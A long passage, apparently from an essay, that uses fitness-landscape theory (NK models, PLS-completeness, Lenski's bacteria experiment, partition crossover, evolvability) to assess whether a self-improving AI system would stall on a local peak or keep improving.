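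Random uphill climbers can fail too. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, adapts a theorem by Matoušek and Szabó about linear programming algorithms to show that, for large N, there are semismooth landscapes on which a random climber almost certainly needs at least e^(cN^(1/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. This bound eventually outgrows every power of N, but slowly. If c were 1, it would be about 22,000 steps for N = 1,000 and about 10^43 for N = 1,000,000.

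### When every uphill path is long

A short path always exists on semismooth landscapes, so a better rule for choosing steps might find it. Kaznatcheev's main result covers landscapes with no short path. It concerns a class of problems called *PLS*, for polynomial local search. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a first design, score any design, and either find a fitter neighbour or confirm that there is none. NK landscapes with small K qualify. Each step of the climb is therefore quick, but the climb may take a very large number of steps.

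A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in PLS. Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be PLS-complete. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of rules, each worth points. A rule might award 12 points if switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off. Kaznatcheev turns each switch into a part that contributes nothing by itself. Each rule becomes another part, which depends on the rule's two switches and contributes the points the rule awards. K = 2 is enough because each rule part depends on two others. Uphill paths in the puzzle correspond exactly to uphill paths on the landscape.

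Some of these puzzles, and therefore some NK landscapes with K = 2, have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. No rule for choosing among single-part improvements can reach a peak quickly from those points, whether or not the general belief about PLS is true. If the belief is true, no polynomial-time method, including evolution with recombination or neutral drift, can find a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2. At K = 1, a computer can quickly find even the highest peak.

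A searcher is worse off if it can only test designs and can't see how their scores are produced. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez note that no polynomial-time method can find local peaks in general under that restriction, and that this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. An AI system faces the same restriction if it learns nothing about a change except its benchmark score.

Even sparse interactions among parts can make a landscape hard to climb. Kaznatcheev and Volgering built such a landscape from groups of eight parts linked in a chain, with interactions only within a group or between adjacent groups. From one starting design, every uphill path is exponentially long. By contrast, if all interactions are between pairs of parts and form a tree, with no loops, no uphill path in a landscape with N parts can exceed N(N + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 parts. The chain is hard only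 for methods that climb, and one that works through it group by group can find the best design quickly.

### Gains that shrink without stopping

A very long climb has to consist mostly of tiny steps. If fitness rises a thousandfold in total, at most 694 steps can raise it by 1% or more, and at most about 69,000 can raise it by 0.01% or more. In general, the typical gain after *t* steps can't be much larger than a constant divided by *t*.

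On a smooth landscape, gains shrink much faster than that. Strimbu's simulations matched the theoretical expectation that the fitter neighbours' advantage over the current design decays exponentially. On a hard landscape, gains can't keep shrinking that fast, because they would soon be smaller than the smallest difference between any two designs, and the climber would then have reached a peak.

In 2019 Kaznatcheev proposed that gains on hard landscapes instead shrink as a *power law*, meaning that they are proportional to a negative power of the elapsed time. Gains that halve every 1,000 steps shrink by a factor of about 10^30 in 100,000 steps, whereas gains proportional to 1/*t* shrink only a hundredfold between step 1,000 and step 100,000. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, the result is "effectively unbounded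 growth in fitness". Fitness keeps rising for longer than anyone could observe, even though the landscape is finite and never changes.

An exponentially long climb requires a very precise measure of fitness. A benchmark of 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks has only 1,001 possible scores, so a walk that raises the score at every step can take at most 1,000 steps. If the true landscape contains an exponentially long uphill path, most of that path looks like a plateau on the benchmark. A climber that keeps only measurable gains will stop on the plateau, even though every further step along the path would improve its true fitness.

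### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The best-known evidence of continued improvement in a fixed environment comes from Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. It began in 1988 with 12 populations descended from one ancestor. Each day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive ancestors and let them compete with their descendants. The descendants' relative fitness is their growth rate in that competition divided by the ancestors' growth rate.

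Two formulas describe the first 50,000 generations reasonably well. One has a ceiling, at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law with no ceiling, in which fitness after *t* generations is

(0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both formulas in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, running more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. The formula with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

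Fitness can increase without limit but extremely slowly. Under the power law, the bacteria take less than six years to become 1.5 times as fit as their ancestor, about 120 years to become twice as fit, and about 8,500 years to become three times as fit.

*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) refitted both kinds of formula to the data from the first 50,000 generations. The power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the formula with a ceiling explained 68.2%, so the shape of the curve barely distinguishes them. The later gains are better evidence, but they count against a ceiling of 1.70 and leave a higher one possible.

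The experiment is consistent with Kaznatcheev's theory but offers little specific support for it. A simpler model, also from Lenski's group, derives the same power law from two known effects. Helpful mutations compete within a population, and each tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit. The first five mutations to spread in one population also suggested a fairly smooth landscape. Kaznatcheev cites an estimate that as few as 100 helpful mutations spread through a population in the first 20,000 generations. The *E. coli* genome has more than four million letters, so even an easy landscape could have plenty of improvements left after 100 steps.

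One population had both the lowest fitness and the smallest gain, 2.5%. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it is stuck in a region with fewer opportunities, though it was still improving. Three others had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and these were the fittest of the nine, but their advantage was modest. If they had evolved 100 times as fast, they would have been about 50% fitter than the rest under the power law, but a typical pair of populations differed by only several percent.

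### Finding the best design

Finding the best design of all is harder still. Whether any design scores above some target is a question in *NP*, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, in this case by scoring the design. The hardest problems in the class are called *NP-complete*, and most computer scientists believe that they have no polynomial-time solution, though this too is unproved.

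*NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) reviews how hard it is to find the best design in the NK model, where each part interacts with K others. The problem is NP-complete if those others are chosen at random and K is 2 or more. If they are adjacent and K is fixed, a computer can find the best design quickly. For example, when each part depends on the next two in a row, the computer can work along the row and, for each of the four possible settings of the latest two parts, keep only the best way to set all the earlier ones. For 96 parts this takes fewer than 800 look-ups, instead of scoring 2^96 designs. The number of look-ups grows exponentially with K, and at K = 48 it would exceed 10^16.

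The contrast is much smaller for a hill climber, since uphill walks differ only moderately between random and adjacent partners. The quick method also requires knowing which parts interact and what each contributes, so a searcher that has only a total score can't use it.

NP-completeness, like PLS-completeness, describes the worst cases. Other research looks at how far apart the best designs are on typical random landscapes. Chen and Tang prove that NK landscapes have an *overlap gap* when K is a fixed share of N, meaning there is a range of distances at which no two near-best designs lie. When K is at least 31% of N and the landscape is very large, their bounds imply that any two designs differ in at least a quarter of their parts if both are more than about 95% of the way from average fitness to the maximum.

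For some related random problems, mathematicians have shown that such gaps defeat broad classes of algorithm. The argument applies to any algorithm whose answer changes only slightly when the landscape changes slightly. If the random numbers of one landscape were replaced a few at a time until it became an unrelated landscape, a successful algorithm's answer would have to move gradually from a good design for the first landscape to a good design for the second. Along the way, its distance from the original answer would have to take a value that the gap rules out. So on at least some of these landscapes, the algorithm must fail to reach the fitness at which the gap begins.

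Chen and Tang's theorem is about paths between designs and does not by itself set a limit on algorithms. Some methods also work despite gaps. For example, some random systems of equations in zeros and ones have gaps, but the elimination method taught in school solves them quickly because it uses their algebraic structure instead of searching among nearby answers.

### Hard in theory, easy in practice?

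The existence of hard landscapes does not show that they are common. K = 2 is enough to make the NK model PLS-complete, but random landscapes with K = 2 are usually easy to climb. With 96 parts and K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger's climbers reached a peak after 47 steps on average. The exponentially long paths need carefully arranged contributions. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's chain, for example, some interaction weights roughly double from one group to the next.

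Kaznatcheev defends studying worst cases by arguing that nobody knows how the contributions in real organisms are distributed, so an average over random tables is no more realistic. But he also mentions a reason some real landscapes might be unusually easy. Antibodies improve within days, and evolution has probably shaped the immune system to make good mutants easy to find. Engineers likewise tend to choose designs they can improve.

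Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez identify a kind of landscape that many methods can climb quickly. On a *conditionally smooth* landscape, the parts can be ordered so that each part's best state depends only on the parts before it. Once the first part is right it stays right, then the second can settle, and so on. Software can have roughly this structure if the best query depends on the layout of a database but the best layout doesn't depend on the query. Random uphill climbing and several other popular methods are provably quick on these landscapes. Greedy climbing can take exponentially long, so a developer who always adopts the largest available gain might do much worse than one who picks among the gains at random.

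Telescopic Turnip's blog essay *The computational complexity of progress* applies Kaznatcheev's idea to technology. It contrasts lasers with neural networks. Each step towards the laser, from quantum theory to the first prototypes, followed from the one before. Neural networks needed cheap graphics cards, which existed because people wanted to play video games. The essay concludes that central planning suits the first kind of problem, while the second kind needs many independent attempts.

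The graphics card example shows that a search confined to one system may miss changes elsewhere that it depends on, but it is weak evidence of hardness in Kaznatcheev's sense. The essay gives no measure of how long either path was, and a detour through video games took decades, not an exponential number of steps. The essay also attributes the difficulty to the rarity of good moves, whose share of all possible moves shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows. On Kaznatcheev's landscapes, a climber that is not yet on a peak can always find an improvement by testing at most N changes, and the climb takes so long because it requires so many improvements.

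### Why hardness points to a slowdown

Because of this difference, a self-improving system on an exponentially long path slows down rather than stalls. It always has a move that helps, and finding one doesn't get much harder, but the moves add less and less fitness, so each further 10% takes longer than the last. Premise S3, that walks end early, is false on such a landscape. So is premise S4, that greater ability doesn't help, because a system that tests changes twice as fast also climbs twice as fast.

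The overlap gap comes closer to supporting a stall, since it may keep a whole class of methods below a certain height. That height can still be far above the mediocre peaks in the stalling argument. NP-completeness makes it hard to find the best design or prove that it is the best, but a system can improve for a very long time without doing either. A system on a hard landscape appears to stall if its tests are too coarse to detect the remaining gains. More precise tests would let it keep improving, but the number of trials needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting gains a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many trials, which slows progress further.

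## What a more intelligent searcher gains on a fixed landscape

Premise S4 of the stalling argument says that becoming more capable does not free a system from its peak. To test it, we can keep the landscape fixed and vary the searcher. (A system that also changes how it searches raises further questions, which the next section takes up.)

A more intelligent searcher could gain *speed*, testing more changes per day. It could gain better *choice*, picking the promising changes from those available and wasting fewer tests. Or it could gain *coordination*, the ability to change several parts at once so that the changes fit together.

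The three-part landscape from the section on the NK model shows the difference between testing faster, choosing better and changing several parts at once. A climber at 111 has a fitness of 0.70, and its neighbours have 0.63, 0.53 and 0.40. A faster climber rejects all three neighbours sooner but stays at 111. A climber with perfect choice knows without testing that none of them is fitter, so it stays at 111 too. Only a climber that switches off parts 2 and 3 together reaches 100, which has a fitness of 0.83.

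Choosing better changes helps a climber that isn't stuck yet, which is why the greedy climber reached 100 more often than the random one. But no uphill path leads from 001, 011 or 111 to 100, so even a climber that could see the whole landscape, if limited to single uphill changes, could reach 100 from only five of the eight starting designs, the same number as the greedy climber.

### How far speed goes

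A faster searcher can get off a peak if it uses its extra tests to try larger moves, which change more parts at once. With 96 parts, there are about 730 times as many ways to change four parts as to change two. A searcher that becomes a thousand times faster can test every set of four in less time than it used to need for every pair. It needs to be about 18 times faster again to test every set of five in the same time as every set of four, and about 15 times faster than that for every set of six.

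On a fully random landscape, even a thousandfold speed-up gains little height. The best of 1,000 random designs with 96 parts scores about 0.60, and the best of a million scores about 0.64. The highest peak is at about 0.81, so the speed-up closes less than a fifth of the remaining gap. For speed alone, S4 is literally false on such a landscape, but the small gain only slightly weakens the stalling argument.

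### Knowing which parts interact

A searcher can do much better if it knows which parts depend on each other. At a local peak, changing any one part lowers fitness. If two parts don't interact, changing both adds the two losses together, so a pair of changes can help only if the parts interact. With 96 parts and K = 2, each of the 96 tables links three parts and therefore three pairs, so at most 288 of the 4,560 pairs are worth testing. The same reasoning rules out any larger set that splits into groups with no interaction between them, which leaves roughly 1,600 of the 142,880 sets of three. When every part depends on every other, knowing the interactions doesn't rule out any sets.

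The computer scientist Darrell Whitley and colleagues have built several search methods on such knowledge. The most powerful is *partition crossover*, which combines two parent designs that are usually both local peaks. *Optimizing One Million Variable NK Landscapes* (Chicano, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a design of 18 parts. The parents agree on six parts and differ on twelve. With the six shared parts held fixed, the other twelve fall into three groups that don't affect each other. The method takes each group from whichever parent has the better version. Three comparisons find the best of eight combinations, and with *q* groups, *q* comparisons find the best of 2^*q*.

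In the earlier design made of 32 separate copies of the three-part landscape, a greedy climber from a random start reaches the better peak of each copy with probability 5/8, so it reaches all 32 about once in 3.4 million attempts. If eight greedy climbers start from different random designs, the chance that all eight miss the better peak in a given copy is (3/8)^8, or about 0.04%. Partition crossover can then take the best result for each copy, which yields the highest peak of the whole design about 99% of the time.

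Chicano and colleagues tested the method on much larger landscapes. When the parts formed a row and each interacted with the next two, their program found the highest peak on landscapes with up to a million parts, and its running time grew only in proportion to the number of parts. A computer can also solve such landscapes by working along the row, as the previous section described, but this program used only information about which pairs of parts interact. On landscapes with 1,000 parts, the running time grew slightly faster than exponentially as interdependence (K) rose from 1 to 5.

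With random partners and K of 2 or more, finding the highest peak is NP-hard, and nobody knows how close the programs came to it. Still, in a typical five-minute run with a million parts and K = 3, the best program made 48 successful combinations, with an average of 4,970 groups each. A combination with that many groups is the best of about 10^1,496 possible designs, too many to check one by one at any speed.

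The number of groups falls quickly as K rises. The program made its second parent by changing some parts of the first at random and climbing again. When it changed 15% of the parts, the parts that differed between the parents formed an average of 16,259 separate groups at K = 1, but only 38 at K = 5. Each part interacts with about K(K + 1) others, or 30 at K = 5, so the differing parts link into a few large groups. The program did best at high K when it changed only about 1% of the parts, which kept the parents similar and the groups small. On a fully interdependent landscape, all the differing parts form a single group, so the method can only return the better parent.

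S4 is therefore false for a searcher that knows the interactions on a sparse landscape, and it gets closer to true as the interactions get denser. A designer of ordinary software can often read the interactions from the code, which shows which functions call each other. The weights of a neural network don't show which of them interact, and so many do that a list of the interactions might not help much.

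### Finding the interactions while searching

A searcher that doesn't know which parts interact can sometimes find out from fitness scores alone. Computer scientists call this *linkage learning*. The basic test compares the effect of one change before and after another. At 111 on the three-part landscape, switching off part 2 lowers fitness by 0.30. If part 3 is already off, switching off part 2 raises fitness by 0.20. The two effects differ by 0.50, so the parts interact. If they didn't, the difference would be zero from every starting design.

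Running this test on every pair of 96 parts takes 4,657 scores, as many as a blind check of all single and double changes. But the searcher has to repeat the blind check at every new peak, while it can reuse a list of interactions anywhere on the landscape. *Iterated Local Search with Linkage Learning* (Tinós, Przewozniczek and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that avoids most of the extra scoring by trying changes in an order that makes the comparisons a by-product of ordinary hill climbing. The program also records the strength of each interaction, which is useful when nearly all parts interact but only some interactions matter. The paper proves that the method never reports a nonexistent interaction, though it can miss real ones.

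That proof assumes exact scores. On the 100-task benchmark from the section on neutral networks, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the difference between two effects combines four scores. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 9 points. Almost every pair of parts would then appear to interact a little, and a real interaction of five points would be indistinguishable from noise.

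A searcher can also learn how many parts to change without learning which ones. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas (2026), in *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, gave a language model records of earlier searches and had it write a short program that predicts how well different numbers of random changes will work. One of their test landscapes has 50 parts and a valley just below the top, which a searcher can cross only by changing the last two wrong parts at once. Searches that changed one part at a time never crossed it in 100 runs of 10,000 steps. Standard rules for adjusting the number of changes failed every time too, because they respond to a lack of progress by making smaller changes. The search guided by the language model's program succeeded in all 100 runs, after 1,342 steps on average. (The model's instructions included the mathematical definition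 of the landscape, so it didn't have to discover the valley unaided.)

When crossing the valley required two simultaneous changes, the guided search spent most of its steps guessing which of the 1,225 pairs among the 50 parts to change. When crossing required three changes, the search succeeded in 78% of runs with a limit of 50,000 steps. When it required four, the search always failed, because there are about 230,000 sets of four. A searcher that knew which parts were wrong would have needed one step in every case.

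On NK landscapes with 50 parts and K = 2, the guided search reached an average fitness of 0.739, compared with 0.704 for single changes. Choosing the number of changes at random gave 0.726. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from making several changes at once, and the rest from choosing the number well.

### Science as a map for inventors

People rarely search one part at a time. In *Human search in a fitness landscape*, Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2020) report that participants in several experiments changed about 2.5 parts per attempt on average. People also treat groups of parts as units. One artificial problem with eight parts has 16 local peaks for a climber that changes one part at a time. Vuculescu and colleagues studied how people solved this problem and wrote a program that used the same kinds of move, such as changing a whole group. The landscape was much smoother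 for that program, just as the conversion kit removed a peak from the bicycle landscape.

Scientific theory may help inventors choose such moves. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search through combinations of components. They argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless directions, and encourages them to continue after discouraging results. Ruling out directions improves the choice of moves, and going straight to a useful combination can involve coordinated changes to several components. Persistence helps inventors cross valleys, since an inventor with a theoretical reason to expect a peak on the far side may tolerate a worse design on the way.

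An analysis of patents supports the prediction that science helps most when components are tightly coupled. This fits the NK model, which implies that single changes work well on a smooth landscape even without scientific knowledge to serve as a map. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, applies the idea to business by contrasting Dell with Apple. Dell could do well on gentle slopes through efficient manufacturing, while Apple needed the high, craggy peaks that tightly coupled parts produce and so had more use for a map.

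The comparison with search programs is loose, because partition crossover works worse as interactions become denser, while Fleming and Sorenson found science more useful when interactions are dense. A theory may also predict the result of a combination that nobody has tried, as well as list which parts interact. Patents are indirect evidence about search, since inventors seldom patent their failures. Vuculescu and colleagues note that a later patent study by Martin Ganco found instead that the NK model with single changes describes innovation fairly well.

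### Is there a ceiling on better choices?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the most direct attempt to measure what intelligence adds to search on an NK landscape. Luuk argues that the need to run experiments limits how fast even a superintelligent system could make discoveries, and tests this with a simulation.

Each of the 100 parts of the landscape represents a hypothesis. A *technology tree* specifies which hypotheses an agent must confirm before it can test others, much as a chemist needs a pure sample before measuring its melting point. Most scenarios also include "noise" hypotheses, which never affect fitness. At each step, the agent picks one available hypothesis and uses a fixed amount of resources to test it. If the test raises fitness, the agent keeps the change, and further hypotheses may become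 available. If not, the agent never tests that hypothesis again.

Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the available hypothesis with the largest gain, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would raise fitness, the probability that a test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)*r*

The *intelligence multiplier* is the ratio of this probability for two agents, and it indicates how much sooner the more intelligent one finds its next gain. Luuk compares a "regular" agent with β = 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one with β = 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are good, their chances of success are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If 5% are good, it is 6.2 times as fast. As *r*, the share of good hypotheses, approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed and the multiplier approaches 0.9/0.1,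 or 9. Luuk concludes that the multiplier cannot exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, however hard the task.

The table shows the time until the last gain, averaged over 100 runs. In the scenarios with approvals, ten important hypotheses have an extra delay to model the wait for permission to test them.

| Scenario | K | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Multiplier |
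| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most facts known, no duds | 2 | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, duds | 2 | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 4 | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, approvals | 4 | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 6 | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, approvals | 6 | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

An agent with perfect choice (β = 1) needed 902 time units with physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones. K also differs between these scenarios, but this mattered little because the agent made about nine tests in both. Test speed mattered more than choice quality, since a regular agent with digital tests finished about ten times sooner than a perfect agent with physical ones. Approvals reduced the multiplier because both agents had to wait for them, and the faster agent had less other work to do.

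All the agents ended at about the same fitness, after 9 to 12 gains on average, and the more intelligent ones got there sooner. S4 would predict this, but the simulation's design left little room for any other result. It fixes the time per test, which rules out faster testing, and it lets agents change only one part at a time, which rules out coordinated changes. Luuk argues that crossing valleys would add at most a constant factor, because the agent still has to confirm the same number of hypotheses. That doesn't hold if the valley leads to a higher peak. At 111 on the three-part landscape, an agent with β = 1 that makes only single changes never improves, while one that can switch off parts 2 and 3 together improves after a single test, so no finite factor describes the difference.

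The technology tree also ends the search early. When a test fails, the agent can't repeat it or test any hypothesis that depends on the failed one for the rest of the run. This rule helps explain why Luuk's agents stop after about ten gains, whereas Kauffman and Weinberger's climbers made about 45 at a similar size and K = 4. On a rugged landscape, a change that hurts now may help after other changes, so a sensible searcher would retry some failed ideas.

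The ceiling depends on how the model defines intelligence. The regular agent picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time, whether it has ten to choose from or ten billion. In the digital scenario, it needed nearly ten tests per gain, so almost all its gains came from picking the best hypothesis. A real scientist's hit rate would surely fall as the number of bad ideas grew. If the regular agent picked at random, the multiplier could be as large as 1/*r*, or a million if one hypothesis in a million were good. In the simulation, an agent that picked almost entirely at random was 82 times slower than the superintelligent one in the physical scenario. The gap was limited partly because there were only about a thousand hypotheses and the agent never repeated a test, so it would eventually try them all.

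The model can't show that intelligence has nearly reached its limit at β = 0.9. Perfect choice was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast, but only because the scale defines 1 as always picking the best item from a given list. A more intelligent searcher might think of hypotheses that aren't on the list, or design an experiment that tests many at once. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation also leaves out better instruments, which could shorten later tests. The model still shows that if the list of possible changes is fixed and each test takes a fixed time, even perfect choice can't finish before the necessary tests are done.

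### When everyone takes the same advice

An intelligent adviser can also make searchers more alike if many of them rely on it. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this in communities of 100 researchers on NK landscapes with 20 parts, with K = 9 in the main results. Each part stands for a decision about how to do research. An AI system can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients.

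In each round, a researcher either copies a more successful colleague, tests one random change within their own specialty, or asks the AI. They adopt a suggestion only if it raises their fitness, but a rejected suggestion still uses up their round. The simplest AI advises everyone to copy the ten AI-related decisions of the most successful researcher in the community.

This uniform advice reduced the diversity of the community's designs by about 25% on average. It improved the final results only if the two halves of the problem were largely independent and researchers asked the AI in a small or moderate share of rounds. When the halves depended on each other more, the advice helped little or not at all, and heavy use did harm, because the best researcher's data analysis might depend on that researcher's way of working with patients and so often failed for others. Researchers who could vary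 only five decisions themselves kept a small benefit to the end. Those who could vary 15 often gained at first but ended up worse off than without AI, because the community settled too soon on a mediocre design.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended the practices of a random researcher from the top tenth. This helped only when the halves were largely independent, because the advice still ignored each researcher's other decisions. In the second, the AI examined each researcher's whole design and recommended the single best change. This personalized advice improved results over a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. Recommending the best pair of changes worked better still. Personalized advice also helped more when researchers focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't advise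 on.

The comparison favours personalized advice, however, because the AI is given the results of all ten possible changes, which it needs to recommend the best one. A researcher who explores alone spends a round on each change tested. Part of the benefit therefore comes from saving the researcher nine tests per question, not from tailoring the advice. Making the AI's recommendations sometimes wrong lowered its performance only slightly, but in real research the AI would have to predict results that nobody has measured. Fazelpour and colleagues also point out that researchers would have to write down much of what they normally leave unsaid before an AI could take account of it.

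### A thousand copies of one searcher

A company could run thousands of copies of one AI system to improve its successor, but the copies would add much less if they thought alike. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of thinking of the coordinated change that leads off a peak. The chance that at least one of a hundred copies thinks of it is 63% if they think independently, but still 1% if they always have the same ideas.

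Combining designs also helps only if the designs differ. In the example with 32 copies of the three-part landscape, eight greedy climbers with different starting designs almost always provided all the parts of the best design between them. Eight climbers that start from the same design follow the same path to the same peak, so partition crossover finds no differing parts to combine, and the chance of reaching the top stays at one in 3.4 million.

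The copies could start from different designs, make different random choices or work on different parts of the problem. They could also share results less often. Fazelpour and colleagues found that when researchers copy each other more often, they make faster gains early on but explore less later. A developer could therefore divide the copies into groups that work separately before comparing their best designs.

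AI copies have an advantage over human laboratories because each copy can read another's complete design and every test result. This makes it easier to tailor advice to each design or work out which parts of two designs can be combined. However, it is harder to make the copies differ in judgment. If they all mistakenly believe that some kind of change can't work, none of them will test it, even if they start from different designs.

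## Searchers that change how they search

The searchers in the previous section could be fast or well informed, but each kept the same set of moves throughout. If a self-improving system rewrites the tools it uses to edit its own code, the set of edits it can make changes, and designs that used to be far apart may become neighbours. Premise S4, that becoming more capable does not free a system from its peak, is much harder to defend for such a system.

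### The same designs with different neighbours

In the three-part landscape, 111 is a local peak because the only better design, 100, is two changes away. If a separate switch controls each part, a searcher could rewire the third switch to flip parts 2 and 3 together and leave the other two switches alone. A single flip would then turn 111 into 100. There would still be three switches and eight designs, and every design would keep its fitness.

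| Design | Fitness | Fitter neighbours, old wiring | Fitter neighbours, new wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0.47 | 001, 100 | 011, 100 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 011 | 011 |
| 010 | 0.43 | 000, 011, 110 | 000, 001, 110 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.83 | none | none |
| 101 | 0.40 | 001, 100, 111 | 001, 110, 111 |
| 110 | 0.63 | 100, 111 | 100 |
| 111 | 0.70 | none | 100 |

With the new wiring, 100 is the only peak, so every uphill walk ends there. The bicycle mechanic's conversion kit added a move, whereas the rewiring keeps the number of moves the same and changes only how the switches represent the design.

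Programmers do something similar when they *refactor*, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Suppose ten files each contain a copy of a data format. Switching only one file to a better format breaks the program, so the better version lies across a valley ten changes wide. If a programmer first moves the format into one shared file, the program behaves as before, but a single edit now changes the format everywhere.

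A different wiring can also create a worse trap. If the second switch flips parts 2 and 3 together and the third flips part 3 alone, a climber at 111 can again move straight to 100. But 001 becomes a new local peak with a fitness of 0.50, well below the old trap's 0.70.

These eight designs can be arranged on the corners of a cube, so that each has three neighbours, in 840 different ways. In 180 of them, or about 21%, the landscape has a single peak. The average is two peaks, the same as for random fitness values, because shuffling the designs has the same effect as shuffling their scores. With more parts, a blind shuffle still makes even a smooth landscape as rugged as a fully random one. An arrangement with only one peak always exists, but constructing it directly would require knowing in advance which designs are good.

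The results for a fixed move set therefore don't carry over directly. Kauffman and Weinberger's walk lengths and peak heights describe a climber that stays on one landscape, and each recoding moves the climber to another. The results become relevant again if the recoding is random. When a climber stuck on a peak among 96-part designs picks new neighbours at random, it gets 96 random designs to try, which is no better than making 96 long jumps. To do better, the searcher needs some information about which parts should change together.

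### Evolvability

Rewiring the switches gave 111 one fitter neighbour, where before it had none, but left its fitness at 0.70. The rewiring changed its evolvability, which Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define as a genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. Some of the variants must have a chance of being improvements, but they don't have to be aimed at improvement.

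Evolvability is a disposition, so a design can be evolvable even while it isn't changing, just as a sugar cube is soluble while it is dry. This makes evolvability hard to observe. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, give the example of horseshoe crabs, whose form has changed little since the Jurassic. Biologists still don't know whether the crabs can't easily vary or whether selection has kept them as they are.

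Wagner and Altenberg trace evolvability to the *genotype–phenotype map*, the process that turns an organism's genes (its genotype) into its body and behaviour (its phenotype). Mutations change the genes, but selection acts on the phenotype, so the map determines which changes are available for selection. In the example, the switch settings are the genotype, and the states of the three parts are the phenotype.

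Early attempts to evolve computer programs showed the importance of the map. In 1959, Friedberg tried to evolve programs by mutating their code and selecting the best, but failed because nearly every mutation scrambled the program's behaviour. By 1992, Koza had evolved programs that performed well on complex tasks. He represented each program as a tree and swapped whole branches between trees, so a variant usually received a piece of code that already worked as a unit. Both men relied on random variation and selection. Wagner and Altenberg attribute their different results to how the programs were represented and varied, and call the choice of a suitable coding the *representation problem*.

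Wagner and Altenberg's general answer is *modularity*. A gene often affects several traits, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. In a modular map, most of a gene's effects fall on traits that serve the same function, so a mutation that improves one function rarely damages another. Their opening example is a fruit fly gene called *eyeless*. When researchers switched on this one gene in the wrong places, flies grew whole extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with corneas and light-sensitive cells in working order.

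This modularity concerns the map from genes to traits, whereas the blocks in the NK model, which gave the lowest peaks for a given K, concern how parts affect fitness. The two need to match, because if two traits are useful only in combination, a map that changes them separately creates a valley that a map changing them together would remove. The Austrian biologist Rupert Riedl proposed in 1975 that selection favours maps that imitate the functional organization of the traits.

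It is less clear how selection could produce such a map, since a map brings no benefit until a later mutation makes use of it. One possibility Wagner and Altenberg review is that selection might suppress the side effects that link a trait under pressure to change with traits that should stay the same. In their simulation this was slow, taking about 4,000 generations to increase the variability of one trait, while the trait itself moved by 14 standard deviations. Another possibility is that new genes might survive mainly if they disturb little that already works, which would make the genome more modular as it grows.

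A third possibility is that a better map spreads along with the improvements it produces. This works only without sexual recombination, which separates the genes for the map from the genes for those improvements. If developers copied an AI agent whole, its search methods would stay with the gains they produced. If developers instead assembled each new version from the best pieces of many agents, a good search method could easily be separated from its gains and fail to spread with them. In 1996, Wagner and Altenberg thought too little was known to judge whether any of these mechanisms explained modularity in nature.

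### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Perhaps the simplest thing a searcher can adjust is how many changes it makes at a time. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether selection would find the right number. The experiments used Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. A program's copying speed doubled with every new logic function it could perform.

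Clune and colleagues first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from one mutation per 100,000 copies to ten per copy, for about 15,000 generations each. Populations did best with about 4.6 mutations per copy. They then let the rate itself mutate and evolve, starting either far below this optimum or at ten per copy. In both cases the rate ended far below the optimum, even though the populations that started at ten passed through the optimum on the way down.

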